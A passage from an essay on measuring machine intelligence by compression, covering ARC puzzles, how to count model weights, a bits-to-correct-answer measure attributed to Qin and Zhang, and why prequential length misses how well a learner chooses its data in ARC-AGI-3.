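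Measuring compression the same way gives an odd result for ARC. A typical puzzle contains a few hundred bytes of information, while the weights of a model with 176 billion parameters take up tens of gigabytes even at three bits each. If one includes the weights in the compressed size, the model compresses the puzzles far worse than CompressARC does, although it solves many more. Leaving them out ignores all the experience the model gained in pretraining. A reasonable compromise would divide the size of the weights among all the tasks the model can do, but someone would have to choose which tasks to include, and much of the result would depend on that choice. Chollet's formula has the same problem, since someone has to choose its range of tasks and the value of each.

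Qin and Zhang measure what a complete system contributes, including its tools and search, without counting its prior knowledge. Sender and receiver share the system, and the score is the number of bits the sender must add for the receiver to produce an acceptable answer. If one of the system's first 1,024 attempts succeeds, the sender can identify it with a 10-bit number, plus one bit to indicate the method. If none does, the sender has to encode an answer directly, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. The measure can detect that a tool helps even when the success rate is close to zero. But it favours systems with more built-in knowledge, so it can't replace Chollet's adjustment for priors.

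Prequential length also doesn't measure how well a learner chooses what to learn from, because it scores the learner on a stream of data that someone else has put in order. In ARC-AGI-3, the player's own actions produce the stream. One player may test the right button early and finish in 20 moves, while another presses buttons at random for 200. The second player could predict each of those 200 results just as well and would still be the worse learner. Counting moves captures this difference, and so does the expected reward in Legg and Hutter's measure if the rewards depend on finishing early.
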